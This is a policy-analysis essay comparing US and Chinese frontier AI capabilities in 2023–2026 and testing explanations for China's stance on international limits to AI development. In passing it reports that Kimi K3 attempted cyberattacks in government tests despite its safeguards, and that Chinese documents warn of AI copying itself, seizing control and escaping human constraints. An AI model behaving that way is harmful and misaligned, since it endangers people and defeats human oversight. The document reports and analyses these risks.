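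A week after the release, the British and American testing centres published a less favourable result. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a second test, models had to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. The two centres did not convert these results into a gap in months.

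By late November the gap seemed to be reopening. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, missed its planned launch date for GLM-5.5, and the launch could slip into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. Ahmed (2026) estimated in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

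### Chips and data centres

The gap in computing power is much wider and does not appear to be closing. McGuire expected China to produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire and Anthropic both argue for tighter export controls, but a Chinese chip shortage could also support the case against them, since it gives Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry faster.

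China's chip production understates the compute its companies can use, because they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one American advantage in compute is therefore a better guide to the present balance. The rule of 19 November 2026 on remote access could cut off rented chips, which would make production figures more relevant.

The largest data centres show a similar imbalance. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but too few good chips.

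### Why the estimates differ

The estimated size of the gap depends on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported and about eight months behind on CAISI's. The two sets give similar results on well-known public tests. In one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on a private test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and on a partly private test of abstract reasoning they scored 46% and 79%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably the better guide. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the outcome, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

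Percentage gaps are harder to interpret. Stanford put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026 (also reported by Caixin Global, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated it at 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These differences more likely reflect different measures than a gap that tripled in two months and then shrank by two-thirds. The percentage gap can also be small despite a long lag if the test is too easy to separate the best models.

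Even when analysts agree on the scores, they can count the months of lag in several ways. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. Counting from the newer, better American model underestimates the lag, and counting from the older one overestimates it. CAISI avoids the choice by fitting trend lines. Epoch counts from the better model, so its figure is low on the day of a Chinese release and rises daily until the next one.

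All of these estimates leave out models that companies have not released. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released less than two months earlier in February. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, argues that the true gap was about six months because Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February. Chinese companies also hold models back, though the comment assumes that Moonshot released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. For a freeze on development, the relevant gap is between the models inside the laboratories, so most published figures probably understate China's lag.

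Open-weight releases add to this effect. Once Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, anyone can test it at full strength, while the best American model may be available only to its developer and a few partners. But Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If so, outsiders would start to underestimate Chinese models as well.

A small gap also does not show that China could keep up alone. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee's politicians want tougher rules, but independent evidence supports their conclusion. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated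 uses of American models' output for training. According to one of The Business Times' sources, better American safeguards against distillation also contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. In Gan's model, this would mean that diffusion supplied a good deal of China's speed, and American companies have started to restrict it.

Premise 2 therefore holds. China led on a few public tests in 2026, but it trailed on every broad measure of capability and was far behind in compute. It is unclear whether China was ever close enough to count as roughly level, because K3 suggests that it was in July while the chip figures suggest otherwise.

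### How China describes its own position

Beijing will act on its own estimate of the gap, which may differ from Epoch's or CAISI's. China Daily, a state newspaper, published several Chinese views in October 2026, though none from a serving official. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Two to three years is much longer than Epoch's maximum of 14 months, so Zhang may be exaggerating the progress or measuring something broader than test scores.

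Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a state research academy for information technology, thought Chinese models were broadly comparable to the best foreign ones in basic capabilities, but saw weaknesses in harder reasoning, the use of software tools and original innovation. The computer scientist Tang Jie also considered high-end chips a weakness.

Public statements like these also serve the speakers' purposes. Anthropic observes that executives of Chinese AI companies complain about the shortage of American chips, while it is mainly officials and state media who call the export controls futile. Executives who want chips have reason to stress the shortage, and officials who want Washington to drop the controls have reason to play it down. American officials have their own incentives. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) replays a clip of Bessent saying China was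 "trailing substantially". R. David Edelman, a former White House official, responds in the same programme that the lead is three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asks.

If Chinese leaders share Zhang's estimate, the hypothesis implies that they are nearly ready to bargain over limits on models. But if they judge parity mainly by chips, it is many years away, and the hypothesis implies that they will keep refusing.

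### Gap and conduct by year

The table sets the gap beside what China did. The estimates come from different methods, so small changes between rows mean little.

| Period | Gap between leading models | China abroad | China at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | at least 8 months in November | announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, signed the Bletchley Declaration | began security assessments of public chatbots |
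| 2024 | 14 months in May | met the United States in Geneva, declined the Seoul Ministerial Statement, agreed to human control of nuclear weapons | published a safety framework |
| 2025 | about 8 months in December | signed the Paris statement, proposed a world AI organisation | launched a safety institute, revised the framework |
| January–June 2026 | 2 to 8 months | agreed to a new dialogue with Washington | Xi raised loss of control in a discussion of future technologies |
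| July–October 2026 | weeks on general rankings, more on cyber tasks | founded the world organisation, held the first dialogue session, accepted an incident channel | revised the framework again, proposed export controls on AI |
| November 2026 | widening, perhaps to 9 months | met Trump in Shenzhen, called for more communication on AI risks | published a stark warning in the party's theory journal |

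China had more contact with the United States on AI in 2026, when the gap was smallest, than in the three previous years combined. That fits the parity hypothesis, but the hypothesis is about limits that would constrain China's catch-up, and China accepted none in any row of the table. Because the number of limits stayed at zero, it did not vary with the gap. The record is consistent with the hypothesis, under which China need not accept such limits before rough parity, but almost any pattern of meetings and declarations would have been consistent with it too.

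The growth in talks is also less regular than the table suggests. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in the month when the gap was widest by Epoch's measure. The following January, by Zhang's account, DeepSeek's R1 model brought China much closer to the frontier. The two governments then held no AI talks for more than a year and a half.

### Did nearness to the frontier make Beijing more cautious?

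China's attitude to safety may have changed before its attitude to limits. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 Shanghai conference, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low-priority concern and thought it was enough to regulate applications. Lu says leaders began to take safety more seriously as Chinese models neared the frontier. Xi had previously put safety near the end of his remarks, if he mentioned it at all, but in Shanghai he gave prominence to "inherent and secondary" risks and to early warning.

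Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the same forum that the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She is less sure what he meant, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees no clear sign that the leadership worries about AI pursuing goals of its own.

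Lu's timing is right for Xi but not for the Chinese government as a whole. China's UN ambassador spoke of a stop button in July 2023, when no Chinese model matched GPT-4. The first edition of China's AI safety governance framework, in September 2024, already listed the possibility of AI copying itself, acquiring resources and trying to seize control from people. The change in 2026 was in who said such things and how prominently.

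The institutions fit Lu's account somewhat better. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Chinese universities, laboratories and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the American and British safety institutes. The association represents Chinese experts internationally and has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Its launch also coincided with the Paris summit, where China needed such a body to take part on equal terms, so the summit may explain the timing as much as R1 does.

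China published the third edition of its safety framework in September 2026. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), it covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Self-improvement was also central to Amodei's case for pacing, published the same month. The researcher Gabriel Wagner thinks Amodei and the Chinese government have more common ground than people might assume. But the framework is guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

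The party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further in a November essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Arcesati describes an earlier Qiushi essay, published the day before Xi's July speech, as taking a broader view of human control that emphasised preserving human judgement and power.

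The Qiushi essay is hard to reconcile with the view that the gap alone explains Chinese caution, because it appeared when the gap was probably widening again. Models had kept getting more capable, and a series of hacking incidents had made the danger easier to imagine.

Even if Lu is right, this would not quite confirm the parity hypothesis. Lu gives two reasons for the change. One resembles Eric Xu's argument that laboratories see the risks only once their own models are powerful. The other is that a country that wants to sell AI worldwide needs to show it shares its customers' concerns. A government could be persuaded by both and still refuse an arrangement that would keep it in second place. Lu also says it is not yet clear whether China will act, since it so far imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

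### Limits on China's own companies

China already restricts its own AI companies, but this does not show that it would accept limits from outside. Beijing can drop its own rules whenever they become inconvenient, and the United States cannot enforce them, so they cannot lock in an American lead. In one respect, domestic rules are still a severe test of China's willingness to accept limits. They slow only Chinese laboratories, so any real delay would hinder China's efforts to catch up more than an equal slowdown in both countries would.

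China's main domestic limit on AI developers has been review before release. Regulators started a register of algorithms in 2022, a year before they introduced security assessments for chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test their chatbots with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, mostly about political and other forbidden content. The rules do not apply to models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model without this review and use it to build the next one.

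The review may become stricter. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International, says that regulators shifted their focus in 2026 from what AI says to what it does. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, expects more testing of capabilities before release and tighter rules on what companies may publish. If Beijing held back a strong model because it was dangerous, that would be the first Chinese limit in this record to seriously slow the country's catch-up. It would show that Chinese leaders will accept some delay for the sake of safety, but not that they will let Washington hold them to such limits.

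There is no public case of this yet. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results as of 2025. The known delay in 2026, to GLM-5.5, came from American measures.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one aim was to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. The controls would cover models that contain restricted technology and run overseas. They would exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and anything already in the public domain. Open-source exports would get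 simplified licences. Consultation closed on 15 November.

These controls would limit who receives Chinese technology, not what Chinese laboratories may develop. Like a ban on releasing weights, they might slow China's catch-up a little, but they might also help it by keeping Chinese methods from American competitors. Either way, they are not much like a cap on capability.

Like the controls on rare earths, they suggest that China's principles change with its position, since by 2026 it had AI technology worth guarding. But the change since the 2023 Initiative is smaller than it looks, because China had already put some AI techniques, such as recommendation algorithms, on its list of restricted exports in 2020.

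### Three changes at once

The trend since 2023 cannot by itself show that a narrower gap made China more willing to engage, because American policy and the danger from AI changed over the same period. Models became capable enough to break into real companies' systems. The United States changed course on chip controls more than once, and the Trump administration proposed an incident channel after showing little interest in AI talks for a year. Any of these changes could have led Chinese officials to engage in 2026, and no statistical method can separate their effects with only four years of evidence from one country.

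The moments when the three moved in different directions are more useful. In May 2024 the gap was wide, the models were much less dangerous and Washington was restricting chips, but it also wanted to talk, and the two sides met. In early 2025 the gap had shrunk, but Washington had a new president and soon a tariff war, and the two sides did not meet. In November 2026 the gap was probably growing, but Washington still wanted to talk, and so did Xi. Direct talks seem to have depended more on American interest than on the gap, so the number of meetings is not evidence for the hypothesis.

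The next year may provide a better comparison. If the November rule and the measures against distillation widen the gap while models become more dangerous, the parity hypothesis predicts that Beijing will resist limits on development at least as firmly as before. If danger matters more than the size of the gap, Beijing should show more interest in such limits despite being further behind. McGuire would expect the same if the gap became large enough to look hopeless, so either danger or the gap could then explain a Chinese offer to accept limits. A refusal would be no easier to interpret, because the American measures that widened the gap would also have given Beijing a new grievance.

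## Other explanations of China's conduct

The parity hypothesis depends on premise 5, that China refuses limits because it is behind. At least six other explanations account for much of the same conduct. Some also start from China's trailing position but lead to a different conclusion. Each predicts something that the parity hypothesis does not, though events have tested few of these predictions.

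### Pressure

McGuire agrees that China will refuse meaningful limits as long as it expects to catch up, but thinks fear would change its mind sooner than parity would. On this account, China worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists getting dangerous models. If it saw no hope of closing the gap and was frightened by American models, it would negotiate. It would also be more likely to comply with an agreement, because it would expect the United States to use its better models to detect cheating. McGuire thinks tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

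Others in Washington reason similarly. Bessent said the United States was able to discuss AI safety "because we are in the lead" (quoted in Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, 2026). An opinion article in Townhall in May 2026 blamed the failure of the Geneva talks on a lack of leverage, which it said now exists. But the American lead was at its widest in the month of the Geneva talks, by Epoch's measure, so if leverage comes from the lead, Washington had more of it then. The argument works better if leverage comes from the models, which had become far more dangerous by 2026.

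If McGuire is right, China will start asking for limits once the gap looks impossible to close, whereas the parity hypothesis predicts further refusals. This is untested, since the gap peaked at 14 months. McGuire's prediction is also hard to refute, because its defenders can respond to any Chinese refusal by saying the gap was not yet wide enough.

### Limits as a weapon of the weak

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue the opposite of the parity hypothesis. They think China strongly favors AI arms control because it is behind. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies.

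Dodge and Hochberg argue that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would make them, while the Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies did not. China trails in large general models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's violations of arms control agreements. They want the United States to sign no treaty and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and trained people, which they think could preserve the American advantage in these inputs for five to ten years.

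Dodge and Hochberg share the parity hypothesis's premise that China is behind and wants to catch up. But they expect China to cheat on an agreement it signed, while under the parity hypothesis it would comply. A government that is behind would refuse a freeze if it expected to comply, but would have good reason to propose one if it expected to cheat. So if Dodge and Hochberg are right, we would expect China to campaign for binding limits on everyone and object only to inspections.

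China has done little to suggest that it engages in AI governance to slow American laboratories. The slowdown calls of September 2026 were an excellent opportunity for a government with that aim. Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Beijing could have welcomed the idea while still protesting about chips, but its spokesman complained of fearmongering. In the texts it drafted itself, China asks for shared technology and proposes no caps. The only evidence that fits this explanation well is the report that Chinese diplomats floated a "pause".

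Dodge and Hochberg support the charge of cheating with China's conduct under trade agreements and other countries' conduct under arms treaties. China's compliance with the test ban is disputed. China might well cheat on an AI agreement, and Washington would need to guard against that, but this would not show that cheating is why China wants one.

### Shared danger

Those who collect Chinese statements of concern are more hopeful. MIRI reads the statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. If China wants this strongly enough, it would accept limits now, provided they applied equally to the United States.

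The Center for American Progress offers a self-interested motive for China's engagement. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party probably believes it can control Chinese laboratories, but it cannot stop an American company from releasing a model too early under pressure from investors. It therefore benefits from American restraint and might accept some restraint itself in exchange.

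Several Chinese experts sound receptive. Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first in an interview with a People's Daily commentator, published under the headline "Better slow than sorry" in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Gao Wen told the Hong Kong forum that development was paramount, but Faisal reports that even he would restrict systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. That exception could come to cover many systems, since laboratories in both countries are trying to build AI that improves itself.

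On this view, China should accept an equal and verifiable freeze while it is still behind, whereas the parity hypothesis predicts that it would refuse. Amodei had said he would support a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, though he thought the chances very low, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). On 8 December 2026, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China agreed to a coordinated slowdown.

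The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor rejected the idea. In the Chinese text from Global Times, she said China had noted the remarks. She called for well-judged regulation and prompt improvements to safeguards against loss of control, and said China supported in-depth exchanges on AI safety at the UN and other multilateral platforms. This was milder than the ministry's answer in September. But her line about loss of control is close to one in Xi's July speech, so she may have just repeated the approved wording. A ministry would also be unlikely to commit itself to an idea from the head of a foreign company.

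China has made no conditional offer of its own on AI like those it made on nuclear weapons in 1982 and 2020. This is more telling, because such an offer would be easy to write and would embarrass Washington whether or not Beijing meant it. The nearest thing is a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, published before the September talks. According to the Center for American Progress, the post said that the two sides should separate genuine security threats from mere competition, and that Washington should show that any rules apply equally to American companies. The post also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. These terms could become an opening bid, but so far they appear only in a broadcaster's post.

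Fear can also make a government race harder. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes the Chinese reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model as worry about cyber-defences mixed with renewed urgency to build comparable offensive tools. Chinese officials had asked for access to Mythos but did not get it. A government in that position may conclude that its best protection is to build a similar model itself.

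### Distrust and status

Tong Zhao attributes China's conduct to wariness of a technologically superior counterpart and the memory of the unequal treaties. Either could lead Beijing to refuse a limit it would otherwise accept.

Some of the best evidence comes from Jake Sullivan, who pressed for the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons as Biden's national security adviser. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the agreement's single sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He attributes the delay partly to Beijing's inherent scepticism about American proposals to reduce risk. He also mentions Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a Chinese agreement with Washington would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Neither reason has much to do with catching up in AI.

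Chinese chip policy points the same way. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, says that regulators have stopped Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted because Beijing feared giving Washington leverage (ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*). A government that wanted only to close the gap in models as fast as possible would have allowed the purchases. But blocking them also protects demand for Huawei's chips, and a strong domestic chip industry may be the surer way to catch up in the long run.

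If distrust is the main obstacle, American reassurance should change China's answer even if the gap stays the same. Zhao (2020) made this argument about nuclear weapons in *View From Beijing*, saying that effective engagement would probably require confidence-building measures by the United States. Xiao similarly suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue on AI. Washington has hardly tried this, since it relaxed some chip controls but kept tightening others. A September column in Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

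The 1996 test ban is the best historical case for this explanation. It applied equally to all five recognised nuclear powers, and China may have cared more about being treated as the others were than about matching their strength.

Distrust may, however, be the mechanism behind the parity hypothesis rather than a rival to it. A stronger counterpart is dangerous to deal with because it can gain more by cheating and recover faster if the agreement collapses. If Chinese strategists are wary for those reasons, premise 5 is still true, because being behind causes the distrust that leads China to refuse. Their wariness should then fade as China catches up. The memory of the unequal treaties would not fade in the same way, so only that half of Zhao's explanation clearly competes with the parity hypothesis. Chinese models came close to American ones on general rankings in July 2026, and Beijing was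 as suspicious as ever in September, but two months is too short to show whether distrust fades with parity.

### Display

Ryan Fedasiuk told The Economist that China expresses concern about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad". Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that even if China's engagement has been "more performative than substantive", it gives Beijing a reputation as a provider of public goods. If other countries copy China's rules, Chinese models will already comply, while American companies must build a separate version, leave the market or accept censorship. In 2025 Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies, many of them about AI and the internet.

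Observers who do not accuse Beijing of insincerity have noticed the same incentives. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing was at first unenthusiastic about the Biden administration's wish to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda, then saw that the world expected leadership from the two powers and that taking part had little downside. According to Geopolitechs, China treated the AI dialogue largely as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, as it had treated climate talks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) argues that the government backed China's safety association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

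If China's warnings about AI were purely a display for foreigners, its leaders would sound alarmed at summits but say little to their own officials about the danger. The parity hypothesis, by contrast, is compatible with sincere fear at home. The Qiushi essay of November 2026, which warned about human survival, counts against a pure display because the journal's main readers are party officials. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the essay did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

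Domestic promises are harder to classify. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes how 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resemble the ones companies had made in Seoul. The Chinese companies may have been learning from foreign practice, or they may have wanted foreigners to see them doing so. Nobody has shown that the promises delayed a model.

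Beijing may also be sincere about AI safety but concerned with a different danger. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that ideological control and regime security are at the core of what Beijing means by AI safety. She also warns that the state decides which criticisms of AI may circulate, so collections of worried remarks by Chinese scientists show what the party permits. If the party means censorship when it talks about safety, it can be serious about safety without wanting to limit AI capabilities.

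### The leader's refusal

The simplest explanation is that China accepted no binding limit because Washington offered none. American officials have said so fairly openly. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Six days later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The closest the United States came to an offer that month was a proposal that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. In December, Trump again rejected calls for a pause because he thought restrictions would give China an edge, according to The News International.

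Washington was reluctant even about procedure. Asia Society noted that Beijing had announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington had not yet issued a matching statement. Outside government, MacCarthy and Schonander support talks but not a negotiated agreement, and R Street recommends that American officials talk but sign nothing.

Washington may also have turned down a deal. A Carnegie Endowment commentary of May 2026 says the United States should reject a "chips for safety" trade, meaning looser export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, "just as it was rejected in 2024". Such measures need not include a limit on capability, and a promise would have meant little without inspection. But if Beijing was willing to exercise real restraint in exchange for chips, Washington is at least partly responsible for the lack of an agreement.

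This explanation implies that China would bargain as soon as it received a serious offer, whatever the size of the gap. It explains the lack of an agreement very well but China's behaviour less well. Beijing was unenthusiastic about AI safety talks in 2023, when the Biden administration was pressing for them. China could also have proposed a cap itself, on condition that the United States accepted it too, in any of the documents it wrote: the Global AI Governance Initiative, the 2025 action plan or the founding proposal for a world organisation.

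### The predictions against the record

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Parity hypothesis | China accepts a freeze only once it is roughly level | no freeze offered, and near-parity lasted weeks at most |
| Pressure | China asks for limits once the gap looks hopeless | gap peaked at 14 months, no such request |
| Weapon of the weak | China campaigns for binding limits and resists inspection | hostile to the slowdown calls, though diplomats floated a pause |
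| Shared danger | China accepts an equal, verified freeze while behind | no offer from Washington, no clear answer on 8 December |
| Distrust and status | reassurance changes China's answer while the gap stays the same | signed the 1996 test ban among equals, little reassurance tried in AI |
| Display | China warns foreigners but not its own officials | warned party officials too, but delayed no known model |
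| Leader's refusal | China bargains once it receives a serious offer, at any gap | no offer, and no conditional Chinese proposal |

The parity hypothesis and the weapon-of-the-weak explanation predict opposite reactions to a call for everyone to slow down. China's reaction favours the parity hypothesis, though the chip controls in Amodei's essay gave Beijing another reason for hostility. The record also gives some evidence on whether China's engagement is pure display or a response to shared danger. Warnings to party officials are hard to explain as a show for foreigners, but they are compatible with a government that is worried and also enjoys the diplomatic credit.

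Distrust of the United States explains China's conduct better than the parity hypothesis does when limits require almost no sacrifice. The year of negotiation over the Lima statement makes sense if Beijing suspects proposals because they are American, but is puzzling if it objects only to limits that would slow its catch-up. Both explanations predict that China will refuse limits that require a large sacrifice, so those refusals don't favor either one.

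We also cannot yet distinguish display from the parity hypothesis. Both predict that China will sign texts that do not restrict its laboratories, and they differ only on what China would do after catching up. We cannot distinguish the leader's refusal from the parity hypothesis or from shared danger either, because all three are consistent with a record with no offers.

Mao's mild answer in December is hard to attribute to one cause because three circumstances had changed since September. McGuire could attribute it to a widening gap. Someone who explains China's conduct by shared danger could point to the recent discoveries about encryption, which had alarmed governments. Zhao's explanation would suggest that the question was easier to answer politely because, unlike the September essay, it did not come with a demand to keep chips from China.

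### Opposite advice from the same facts

The choice between the pressure explanation and the parity hypothesis matters most for American policy. Proponents of both accept that China is several months behind, believes it can catch up and refuses to be held back. Those who believe the parity hypothesis conclude that tighter export controls postpone any bargain over a freeze and that Washington should offer a common ceiling or wait, whereas McGuire concludes that looser controls postpone it and that Washington should widen the gap as fast as it can.

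Both could be right about China. It might be very willing to bargain when it is level with the United States or hopelessly behind, and less willing in between, where it has been since 2023. Washington's choice would then depend on which of those two positions it could bring about sooner, and at what risk. To push China from 8 months behind to 18 within two years, export controls would have to hold its progress to about 58% of the American rate throughout. To push it to 24 months behind in the same period, they would have to hold it to a third. Meanwhile, American models would become more capable for another two years without an agreement.

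An agreement that a country accepts because it is weak may also not last. Japan accepted a smaller fleet from weakness in 1922. R Street recounts that the other navies then planned around the treaty for years, and that in 1934 Japan left the system and began to build without restriction. If Beijing signed because its position looked hopeless, Washington would have to keep that position looking hopeless for as long as it wanted the agreement to hold.
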